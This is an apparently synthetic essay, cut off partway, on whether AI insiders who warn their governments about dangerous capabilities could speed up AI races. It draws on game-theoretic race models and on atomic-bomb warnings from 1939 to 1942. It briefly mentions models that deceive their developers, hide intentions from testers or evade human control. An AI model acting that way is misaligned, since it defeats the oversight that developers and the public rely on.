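# Can warning one's own government about AI risk worsen the race to build it?

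## What an AI insider can report, to whom, and how governments may react

People who build advanced AI systems, whether employees, executives, contractors or government scientists, sometimes learn of dangers before outsiders do. These insiders can make a confidential report to officials or a public warning, which rivals can also read. They are often advised to choose the confidential report, on the assumption that a government that learns of a danger will try to reduce it. But officials may instead decide that the technology is valuable and that somebody else is about to have it. That conclusion adds to race dynamics, the pressure on competing companies or states to move faster and take more risk because others may get there first.

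Suppose an engineer who tests models at an AI company finds, partway through a training run, that the new model can, without human help, break into the software that runs power grids. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and her managers intend to finish the training. Safety concerns about unreleased models are now common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many staff at those two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The engineer can keep quiet, press her managers, tell an official in confidence, or call a journalist.

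### Where she can take it

If an AI insider keeps quiet, probably nobody else will speak up. *Call on AI Companies*, which urges AI firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that employees are often the first people able to spot a dangerous development, and potentially the only ones.

Her managers are the obvious people to tell next, since they control the training run and could halt it the same afternoon. How well this works depends a lot on the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies, meaning those whose models are among the most capable. By contrast, Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, imagines a company hotline answered by a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can try to keep embarrassing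 concerns quiet.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, was one of thirteen current and former AI company employees who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accept that staff should use such a process first once it exists and works, but until then they want to keep the freedom to go to the public.

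An insider can also go to a journalist at any point. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* counts disclosures to a media outlet as whistleblowing, along with reports inside the company or to the government. It includes reports of dangers that break no law, though the law may not protect the person who reports them.

### Why officials look like the safe choice

The fullest case for the confidential route is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for the United States that draws on interviews with 66 experts. It defines a dual-use capability as an ability of an AI model that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The scheme is modeled on a practice in the software industry, where a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the people who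 can fix it and gives them time before the flaw becomes public. A government coordinator would collect reports from whoever finds a dual-use capability and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond.

Officials have powers that the engineer and the journalist lack. They can order tests of other companies' models to see how widespread the capability is. They can also compel the model's owner to guard it against theft, press DNA-synthesis firms to screen their orders, or alert allied governments. And somebody in government knows which parts of the grid would fail first, which the engineer does not.

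Confidential reporting can also give defenders time. They can put countermeasures in place before someone exploits the capability only if hostile actors don't know it exists or have no access to a model that has it. A newspaper story would reveal the capability to them immediately, while a confidential report keeps it secret at least until someone leaks the report or a foreign intelligence service obtains it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists both leaks and espionage as ways that awareness spreads.

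This is a good argument in the engineer's case, where patching takes weeks and an attacker could use that time. It doesn't address what officials will want to do with the model once they know about it.

### What officials may do with the report

The insider hopes for mitigation, meaning action that makes the danger less likely or less harmful. Officials might patch the grid, restrict access to the model, or get the company to pause training until defences exist. Several other reactions could do harm.

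Holden Karnofsky's essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Cold Takes, January 2023) describes how a warning about AI can cause acceleration, a decision to develop a technology sooner or faster than planned. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend grasps only that AI could be powerful, and sets out to make sure that the right people build it first. Karnofsky worries most about national security officials, whose attitude he sums up as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He says he has seen something like this happen in several significant instances but shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check the claim.

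Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or effective control of private AI development. Militarisation means turning the technology, or the work on it, towards military or intelligence use. People on both sides of the argument over state control seem to agree that talk of danger leads to it. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer complains that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership, with safety and security among the stated reasons. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for nationalisation from the premise that AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

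Militarisation can happen without any takeover. A model that finds flaws in a power grid so that engineers can patch them can also find flaws for an attacker. An agency that borrows the model to protect its own country's grid therefore also gains a tool for switching off another country's. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* presents the model's dual use as good news because defenders can use the capability, which does help protect the grid. But the proposal also suggests that the US government send credible signals that it does not intend to weaponise such a capability. That advice only makes sense if other governments have reason to suspect it might.

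A report can leak to rivals, since any official who reads it might talk or have their computer hacked by a spy. Leaks also make speeding up less useful to the country doing it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that a leading country's secrets leak, so it cannot stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. If it then introduces new generations faster, its lead stays the same size, and both countries sooner get weapons that make war more destructive.

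Suppression is withholding a finding from people who could act on it, whether by classifying it, shelving it or never forwarding it, and it can happen without anyone intending a cover-up. In 2024 *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that no US agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. It also warned that companies afraid of liability might report too much and overwhelm the people who read the reports. Under those conditions, a report about a deceptive model could sit in a queue for months while the engineer who sent it says nothing more because she believes somebody is dealing with it. This false reassurance is arguably worse than an open refusal, because after a refusal she would know to try elsewhere.

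Officials may also listen to the insider and disagree. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, a top adviser to President Trump on AI, said safety was up to the developers and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." An official who thinks this probably won't act to reduce the risk or race to build AI because of one more report.

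Offices within a government may react differently to the same warning. A civilian agency can be patching the grid in the same week that a military command asks for its own copy of the model, so there may be no single answer to whether the government reduced the danger.

Each reaction also pushes the race in more than one direction. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if the West merged its efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) into a single project close to the US government. Western companies would stop racing each other. The gain might be modest, since regulation could have tempered that race anyway and competition sometimes pushes companies to be safer.

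The effect on the race between the United States and China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, so pooling Western computing power might ease the race by lengthening the American lead. But China might respond by centralising its own development and trying harder to steal the American model. American leaders who had justified the project as the way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause when pausing mattered most. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that this race would probably intensify, though they hold this view loosely and describe their work as a rough note. If they are right, an insider whose warning led to nationalisation would have slowed the race among companies but sped up the more dangerous race between states.

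### Two messages in one warning

Most of the trouble arises because an engineer cannot warn an official that an AI system is dangerous without also revealing that it is possible and that someone is close to building it. Although the danger is a reason for care, an official who doesn't understand it can still hurry because he knows the system can be built.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lies and mistakes are a separate problem. One type is the idea hazard, where a general idea is risky even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works helps even more because it removes the doubt about whether the effort will succeed. Another type is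 the attention hazard, where the harm comes from merely drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already in the open literature. Most of the countless ways to do damage are ineffective, so anyone who singles out an effective one saves an adversary a long search.

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons looks like a real case of warnings drawing an adversary's attention to a weapon. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, describes a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri sent to the head of the group's military committee on 15 April 1999. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. He may have been referring to the US defence secretary William Cohen, who had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November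 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Al-Qaeda began its own programme the month after al-Zawahiri's message, on a budget of a few thousand dollars.

The message is decent evidence because it was a private note that its writer had no obvious reason to slant. But it is one man's account of how his group got interested, and George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced the interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true. Either way, al-Qaeda gained little from the interest, since its first scientist never obtained a lethal strain.

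An enemy overheard Cohen because he was talking on television, whereas the engineer would be talking privately to her own government. That removes one route to harm, but Bostrom's definition covers any agent whom the information enables to do harm, which can include her own government.

Officials in late 2026 probably don't need an insider to tell them that AI is powerful. Anybody who reads the news knows that, and, as Mills notes, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has already helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it would still be news to them which capability is coming, at which company, how reliable it will be, and how soon it will arrive. The insider can't simply leave these details out, because officials need specifics in order to help. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes the US congressman Ted Lieu, who said that being scared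 of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate on, and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was supposed to stop.

An insider can influence which danger the official remembers. The Cold Takes essay recommends stressing that an AI system could harm the people who build it, since this idea, unlike a general alarm about power, gives a listener some reason to move slowly and cooperate. The advice suits some findings better than others. A model that breaks into power grids is an asset to any state that owns it. States have much less reason to want a model that hides its intentions from its own testers, although a confident official may still assume that his engineers would handle it better.

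### What counts as making the race worse

A warning worsens a race if it leads to faster or riskier development than would have occurred without it. Speed and risk usually go together, but two contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether they must. Miles Brundage argues that rapid development is driving companies to cut corners and invites catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps sees most of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. If she is right, a warning might speed up the race and still leave everyone safer. Her argument is a serious one about rivalry between states, but it applies less well to the risk from the engineer's model, which already exists and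 would not become safer if its successor were trained sooner.

The words "than would have occurred without it" matter because governments have their own reasons for acting, so a warning may not have caused what a government did after it. According to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026), President Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies in June 2026 so that the public could share in the wealth. If an insider had privately warned the White House of a grave danger that May, the timing would have made the warning look like the cause, without showing that it was.

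Suppose the engineer's report leads officials to start a crash programme in March. If a competitor's release of a similar model in April would have led them to do the same, her report moved the programme forward by a month. That would usually change little, though it could matter if a budget vote or a decision to deploy fell within that month. If nobody else would have noticed for two years, her report moved the programme forward by two years, and the charge that she worsened the race is much more serious.

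The same reasoning applies to whatever good the report did, and a fair comparison has to include both. In Cold Takes, for example, Karnofsky considers the charge that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk have done more harm than good by attracting investment. He imagines a world without those efforts, which might have more time before dangerous AI arrives but would have almost nobody working on the danger. On balance, he thinks that world would be worse. This is a judgement about an imagined world, and someone who valued the extra time more could reasonably disagree.

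"Without it" is also ambiguous, because the engineer could have stayed silent or called the journalist. Her confidential report may well have sped her government up compared with silence, but it may have slowed the race compared with calling the journalist, since a front-page story would have reached her government and every rival on the same morning.

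## Models of how a warning changes a race

The effect of rivals hearing a warning depends on what they do with the knowledge. Game theorists have built several small mathematical models of this effect. The models show which features of a race determine whether more knowledge makes it safer, and an insider may know something about those features. They cannot forecast how a particular government would respond to a particular warning.

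### When knowing more makes racers less careful

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

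A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1, µ = 2, and neither knows anybody's capability, including its own, each expects to win half the time. If a team at full safety cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But because it wins about half the time, its chance of causing a disaster also rises by half a point. The team therefore gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay at full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

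If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, a weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks, so it takes them. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, and the risk of disaster is 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the other team. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all the leads that chance could produce, the risk is 42%.

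A government that hasn't grasped what its own laboratories can do is roughly like the ignorant teams. It alone learns its strength from a confidential report that stays secret, while everyone learns it from a public warning or a leak. On these numbers, both kinds of knowledge add danger, so the insider would do best to say nothing. But the teams in this model can use information only to decide how hard to race, not for defenses such as patching a power grid.

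There is also an exception when rivals mind losing less (lower enmity) and skill counts for less (lower µ). With both at 0.5, the formulas put the risk at 78% when each team knows only its own capability and at 67% when everything is public. Complete ignorance is still the safest condition, at 50%.

The assumption that the highest score always wins does a lot of the work here. If the slightest lead settles the race, two closely matched teams have every reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state with performance k₁ beats a state with performance k₂ with probability

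e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, about 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

Public knowledge of capabilities then makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the laggard can't catch up by being reckless, but makes them cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, the second effect outweighs the first only when m is above about 6. Below that, in less decisive races, it is safer for both states to know where they stand than for each to know only its own strength.

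They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he gave no proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented some of this. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken fear can't have been the whole cause.

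The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't also test it.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology nears completion and people become sure of what it takes to finish, and they advise policymakers not to believe unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress. An official who reads that a system will certainly work within a year will infer that small leads are about to matter a great deal. If the engineer writing the report has doubts about the reliability of her company's model, stating them is honest and probably also makes the official less likely to hurry.

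In both models each side chooses once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms adjust their pace as they go, and in these models information tends to help. *Racing to Ruin* shows that a firm is more willing to stop if it knows its rival will see it stop, and that delays in information push both firms to more dangerous levels of technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a high risk of disaster rules out endless racing, and that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while before releasing them.

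This seems to describe AI companies better, since they release models often and watch each other closely. It also raises a problem for the advice to report in confidence. An insider who publicly reveals a hidden model shortens the delay that makes restraint difficult, whereas a confidential report tells rivals nothing new.

### A warning that a rival can overhear

In these models, information either arrives or doesn't, and no one decides whether to send it. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, asks when a laboratory would choose to send it. The paper opens with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about its Mythos model. The announcement both warned of a danger and advertised an advance.

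Laboratory A tests its model and finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage, which outsiders can't see. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning is some evidence of progress even if it doesn't mention any. Ding uses q for the probability that a laboratory with such a finding is advanced.

Laboratory A can publish a warning or keep quiet. Publishing brings it a benefit b, which includes the value of the protective work that defenders then do and any outside reward. Preparing the warning reduces A's payoff by between 0 and C, depending on how much checking and redacting the warning needs. If the rival, laboratory B, responds by speeding up its own research, A loses K_H if A is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it isn't, because it has less of a lead to lose.

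B learns from a warning that the danger is real, which makes hurrying riskier, and that A is probably ahead, which makes hurrying more valuable. B hurries only if it puts the chance that A is advanced at or above a threshold, u. Ding's formula is u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L), where v_H and v_L are B's gains from hurrying when A is advanced and when it isn't, c is B's ordinary loss from hurrying, and h is the extra risk from a confirmed danger. With Ding's example values of v_H = 10, v_L = 0 and c = h = 3, the threshold is 0.6. If the warning added no fear (h = 0), the threshold would be 0.3. A frightening warning therefore makes B less likely to hurry, but may not be enough to stop it.

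When q is no higher than u, B never pursues. When q is higher, B pursues some of the time. If it pursued after every warning, many advanced laboratories would stop warning, and the warnings that remained would come mostly from laboratories that weren't worth chasing. The chance of pursuit settles at x = b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 5. Then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8. A laboratory warns if its reporting cost is below b minus its expected loss from pursuit. At b = 1, this threshold is 0.29 for an advanced laboratory and 0.64 for the others. The table shows the effect of doubling the benefit.

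| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Chance that a warning sets off pursuit | 36% | 71% |
| Dangerous findings that end in pursuit | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| Chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |

Pursuit quadruples because there are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to set it off. The last row stays the same, so an observer who checked only which laboratories were warning would see no sign that the race had sped up. At b = 1, a second outcome is possible in which every laboratory keeps quiet because each expects that any warning would be certain to provoke pursuit. Ding dismisses this outcome with a technical argument about what B should infer from an unexpected warning.

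Pursuit by a rival makes an accident more likely, but a warning also prompts defenders to work on protection. Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk if a laboratory's only gain from warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Preparing a warning takes resources, and the laboratory is worse off if its rival speeds up, so it warns only if it expects the protection to outweigh the harm from pursuit. This result can fail if the laboratory is also rewarded for warning, since it may then warn for the reward. In Ding's example, protective work cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit adds 4. Warnings still reduce accidents slightly when b is 4, but when b is 7 the rival always pursues and warnings cause more accidents than they prevent.

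That reassurance doesn't apply to the engineer. Unless she holds shares in her company, she loses little when a rival catches up, so her willingness to speak doesn't show that speaking helps on balance. She may be risking her job, which is good evidence that she is sincere but not evidence of how a rival will react.

Ding's results support the usual advice on confidential channels. If laboratories can report only in confidence and nothing leaks, the rival learns nothing and keeps to its planned pace. More laboratories also report, because they have no pursuit to fear. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes the public warnings safer too. In Ding's example with b = 4, adding one that is somewhat less useful to defenders cuts the chance that a public warning sets off pursuit from 60.6% to 8.3%, and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. The rival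 holds back because frequent pursuit would drive every advanced laboratory into the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings wouldn't be worth pursuing. A confidential channel that reached far fewer defenders could still do worse than publicity.

### When the official is one of the racers

In Ding's model, the rival is another laboratory, and the recipient of a confidential report is a defender who takes a fixed protective step and has no other interest in the matter. Real officials may have many other interests, and possibly the budget for a crash programme, and confidentiality doesn't keep the report from them because they are its recipients.

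In this model, confidential reports might tempt an official to speed up more than public ones would. In Ding's example the less advanced laboratories report only in public, so every confidential report comes from an advanced one, and a reader with a rival company's motives would speed up each time. Laboratories would foresee this and report less, and the favourable figures for confidential channels would no longer hold. An official's motives differ from a rival company's because he usually wants his own country's laboratories to succeed, but he may still race against another country.

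*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries whose governments each choose a normal pace of AGI development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating is a country's best choice, whatever the other does, if the extra chance it gives of coming first, multiplied by A − B, is greater than c.

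Suppose that hurrying alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, and that officials value coming first at 10 and second at 2. The gain from hurrying is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If they put the expected harm from hurrying at 1, they hurry. A warning that raises their estimate of the harm to 3 makes restraint by both countries stable. But the same warning may convince them that AGI is more valuable than they had thought. If they now value coming first at 18, the gain from hurrying is 0.25 × 16 = 4, which exceeds the harm, so they hurry.

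A warning can raise an official's estimates of both the danger of AI and the gain from hurrying to build it. The warning helps if it raises the estimate of the danger by more than the estimate of the gain.

Even when the danger outweighs that gain, countries may not hold back, because each will still hurry if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike, and they argue that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify that each side is keeping its word. A confidential report to one government keeps rivals from learning that powerful AI is within reach, but also from learning why they should fear it.

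*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how afraid governments would have to be to pause rather than race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant fields. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from losing control, C, is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, C can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than losing to a rival.

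The model first considers two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where capability largely settles the outcome. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each would rather pause as long as the other does, so a moratorium serves each state's own interest but depends on trust. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a sprint less likely to succeed, and doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

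A warning that persuaded both governments to raise C from 1 to 3 would therefore turn a race that was certain to happen into one they could agree to stop. But the warning has to be about losing control, because the engineer's finding about power grids might raise the value of winning more than it raises the fear of disaster.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, which requires both states to share the same view of the danger and choose only once.

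*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect to make governments more cautious. If the loser of a race gets almost nothing, a higher estimate of the danger does little to reduce the pressure to move first. It can even increase that pressure when each side believes it is the safer developer. Suppose American officials think their own project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and a Chinese one 20%. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more they gain by making sure the Chinese project doesn't finish first. Chinese officials may believe the same with the names reversed. Roussel and colleagues miss this effect because their model gives every racing state the same 15% chance of catastrophe.

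Officials' confidence in their own engineers may therefore matter as much as their fear of AI. An insider can weaken that confidence by reporting that her company's best safety team failed to control the model and that no other team has a better method. If she blames careless managers instead, officials may become more confident that the right people would handle it safely.

Government involvement doesn't make matters worse in every model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that merging competitors, limiting their resources or having a public project enter the race cautiously can improve welfare in some settings. Much of that result depends on the public project being cautious, and an insider has little say over how a government behaves once it has joined the race.

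### How people behave in a small race

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play an online race game for money, each acting for a technology company, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

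Choosing Unsafe put a winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

Raising the danger from an already substantial 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how safely people played, even though mutual caution would have been a sensible way to play at 90%. A person's taste for gambling did not predict their choices either. The researchers had predicted both effects in advance.

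The other player's last move predicted behaviour much better. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that being behind goes with more Unsafe choices. This link appeared mainly in rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the associations don't establish cause.

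Players of a twenty-minute online game also differ greatly from national-security officials, and they were risking only a few pounds of their own, not other people's safety. Still, if officials react similarly, one sentence about a rival's activities in the engineer's report could affect them more than several pages about the danger. She should include such a sentence only if she has good evidence for it and officials need it to reduce the risk.

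### Putting rough numbers on a report

An insider can set the possible reactions side by side in a simple sum. The one below is an invented illustration, and no study supplies its numbers. It gives the change in the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with staying silent:

change in risk = −P(mitigation) × 4 + P(acceleration) × 5 + P(leak) × 2

Each P is the probability that the report causes that reaction. More than one reaction can happen, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. If the chance is 0.5 for mitigation, 0.3 for acceleration and 0.2 for a leak to rivals, the result is −2 + 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the report makes the world very slightly safer. If the chance of acceleration is 0.4 instead, the result is +0.4. The report makes the world less safe once that chance exceeds 0.32, and no insider could claim to know it that precisely.

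The engineer can use the sum to see what would be worth changing, but with numbers like these she can't use it to decide whether to report. If she finds an office with the staff and authority to fix the problem, and the chance of mitigation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the original result improves from −0.1 to −0.9. Eliminating every possibility of a leak would improve it only to −0.5.

A public warning ensures that rivals learn of the finding. With everything else unchanged, that raises the result from −0.1 to +1.5, and publicity would have to raise the chance of mitigation from 0.5 to 0.9 to offset the increase. But this assumes that a rival's knowledge does harm. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that firms hold back more easily when they can see each other's hidden work, the 2 in the last term might need a minus sign. The confidential report would then score −0.9 and the public warning −2.5.

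## Scientists who told their governments about the atomic bomb, 1939–1942

An insider can only guess at the probabilities in that sum, but the outcomes are known for the atomic bomb. Scientists in four countries warned their own governments about it in confidence, and historians have since read many of the files. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei could split. By April 1939 a French group under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had published evidence that each split releases several neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists in many countries saw that such a chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

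| Warning | What the writers feared | What they asked for | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harteck and Groth to the German war ministry, April 1939 | Another country gaining the advantage of being first | Military attention to nuclear physics | An army nuclear section by June 1939, already planned |
| Einstein and Szilard to President Roosevelt, August 1939 | German work towards a bomb | Uranium supplies and money for experiments | A committee and $6,000 |
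| Frisch and Peierls to the British government, March 1940 | A German bomb, perhaps already under way | Production at once, in secret | A scientific committee in April 1940 |
| Flyorov to Stalin, April 1942 | A secret American project | A return to nuclear research | A small project from September 1942, with other causes |

All of these scientists wanted their governments to do more nuclear research, and most wanted it done quickly. A government that sped up this research had therefore understood them correctly, unlike the friend in Karnofsky's essay who hears only that AI is powerful. These cases show how much a confidential report can add to a race and who else may end up reading it, but they can't show officials turning a plea for caution into a race.

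### A letter the German army hardly needed

On 24 April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist at Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war ministry that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use. They added, "That country which first makes use of it has an unsurpassable advantage" (quoted in Plokhy, *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*). *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) quotes Harteck's later explanation for the letter, that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". The letter was also a bid for funds, and an official reading it would have had trouble separating the warning from the request for money.

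Harteck and Groth's letter probably changed little, because the German state would have had a nuclear programme by the summer without it. Erich Schumann, who ran the army's weapons research, had already told his staff to collect everything published on fission and to prepare a nuclear section. Two physicists at Göttingen, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, wrote to the research ministry in the same month. Their letter reached Abraham Esau, the official responsible for physics, who called a meeting of experts before the end of April and then arranged a ban on uranium exports.

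Once the army became interested, the scientists lost control of the work. According to Popp and de Klerk, the army drafted the Göttingen physicists and took their equipment ten days before the war began. In January 1940 it seized half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, whose Dutch director had to leave because he refused to become a German citizen.

### Einstein's letter and a slow committee

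Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, was mainly responsible for the most famous of the four warnings, but he wanted a well-known name on it. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, told Roosevelt it now seemed almost certain that a chain reaction in uranium could be achieved soon. He called a bomb "conceivable – though much less certain" and said it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money to speed up the experiments.

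The last paragraph of Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt gave the evidence about Germany. It said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. The halt in sales was probably Esau's export ban. If so, Einstein's warning used as evidence a step that a German official had taken within the previous four months in response to a warning from German scientists.

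Something similar may have happened in Germany. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, wrote after the war that his government became interested when it heard that the American military was paying for atomic research. Plokhy can't identify the news Heisenberg meant, since Washington had not yet set aside any money for a bomb. Two governments can start a race if each believes the other is already trying to build the weapon, even if neither is.

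The outbreak of war delayed the letter, which the economist Alexander Sachs handed to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee met on 21 October and agreed to spend $6,000 on materials for experiments. Nearly three years passed before the army began the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

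The US government could also have learned what Einstein told it from other sources. Enrico Fermi, who was working on chain reactions at Columbia University, had briefed the US Navy in March 1939 and received $1,500 for research. On 30 April the *New York Times* reported scientists' view that a small amount of uranium could wreck New York. Einstein's signature brought the matter to the president and led to the creation of an official body, but that body was ineffective, so little was gained.

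### The British calculation that moved Washington

Most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb thought it would take tons of the metal. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi Germany working at the University of Birmingham, asked how much a bomb would need if it used only uranium-235, the lighter form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) put the amount at about one pound, which was too low but much closer to the truth than tons. They estimated that such a bomb would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and that its radioactivity would kill people miles downwind.

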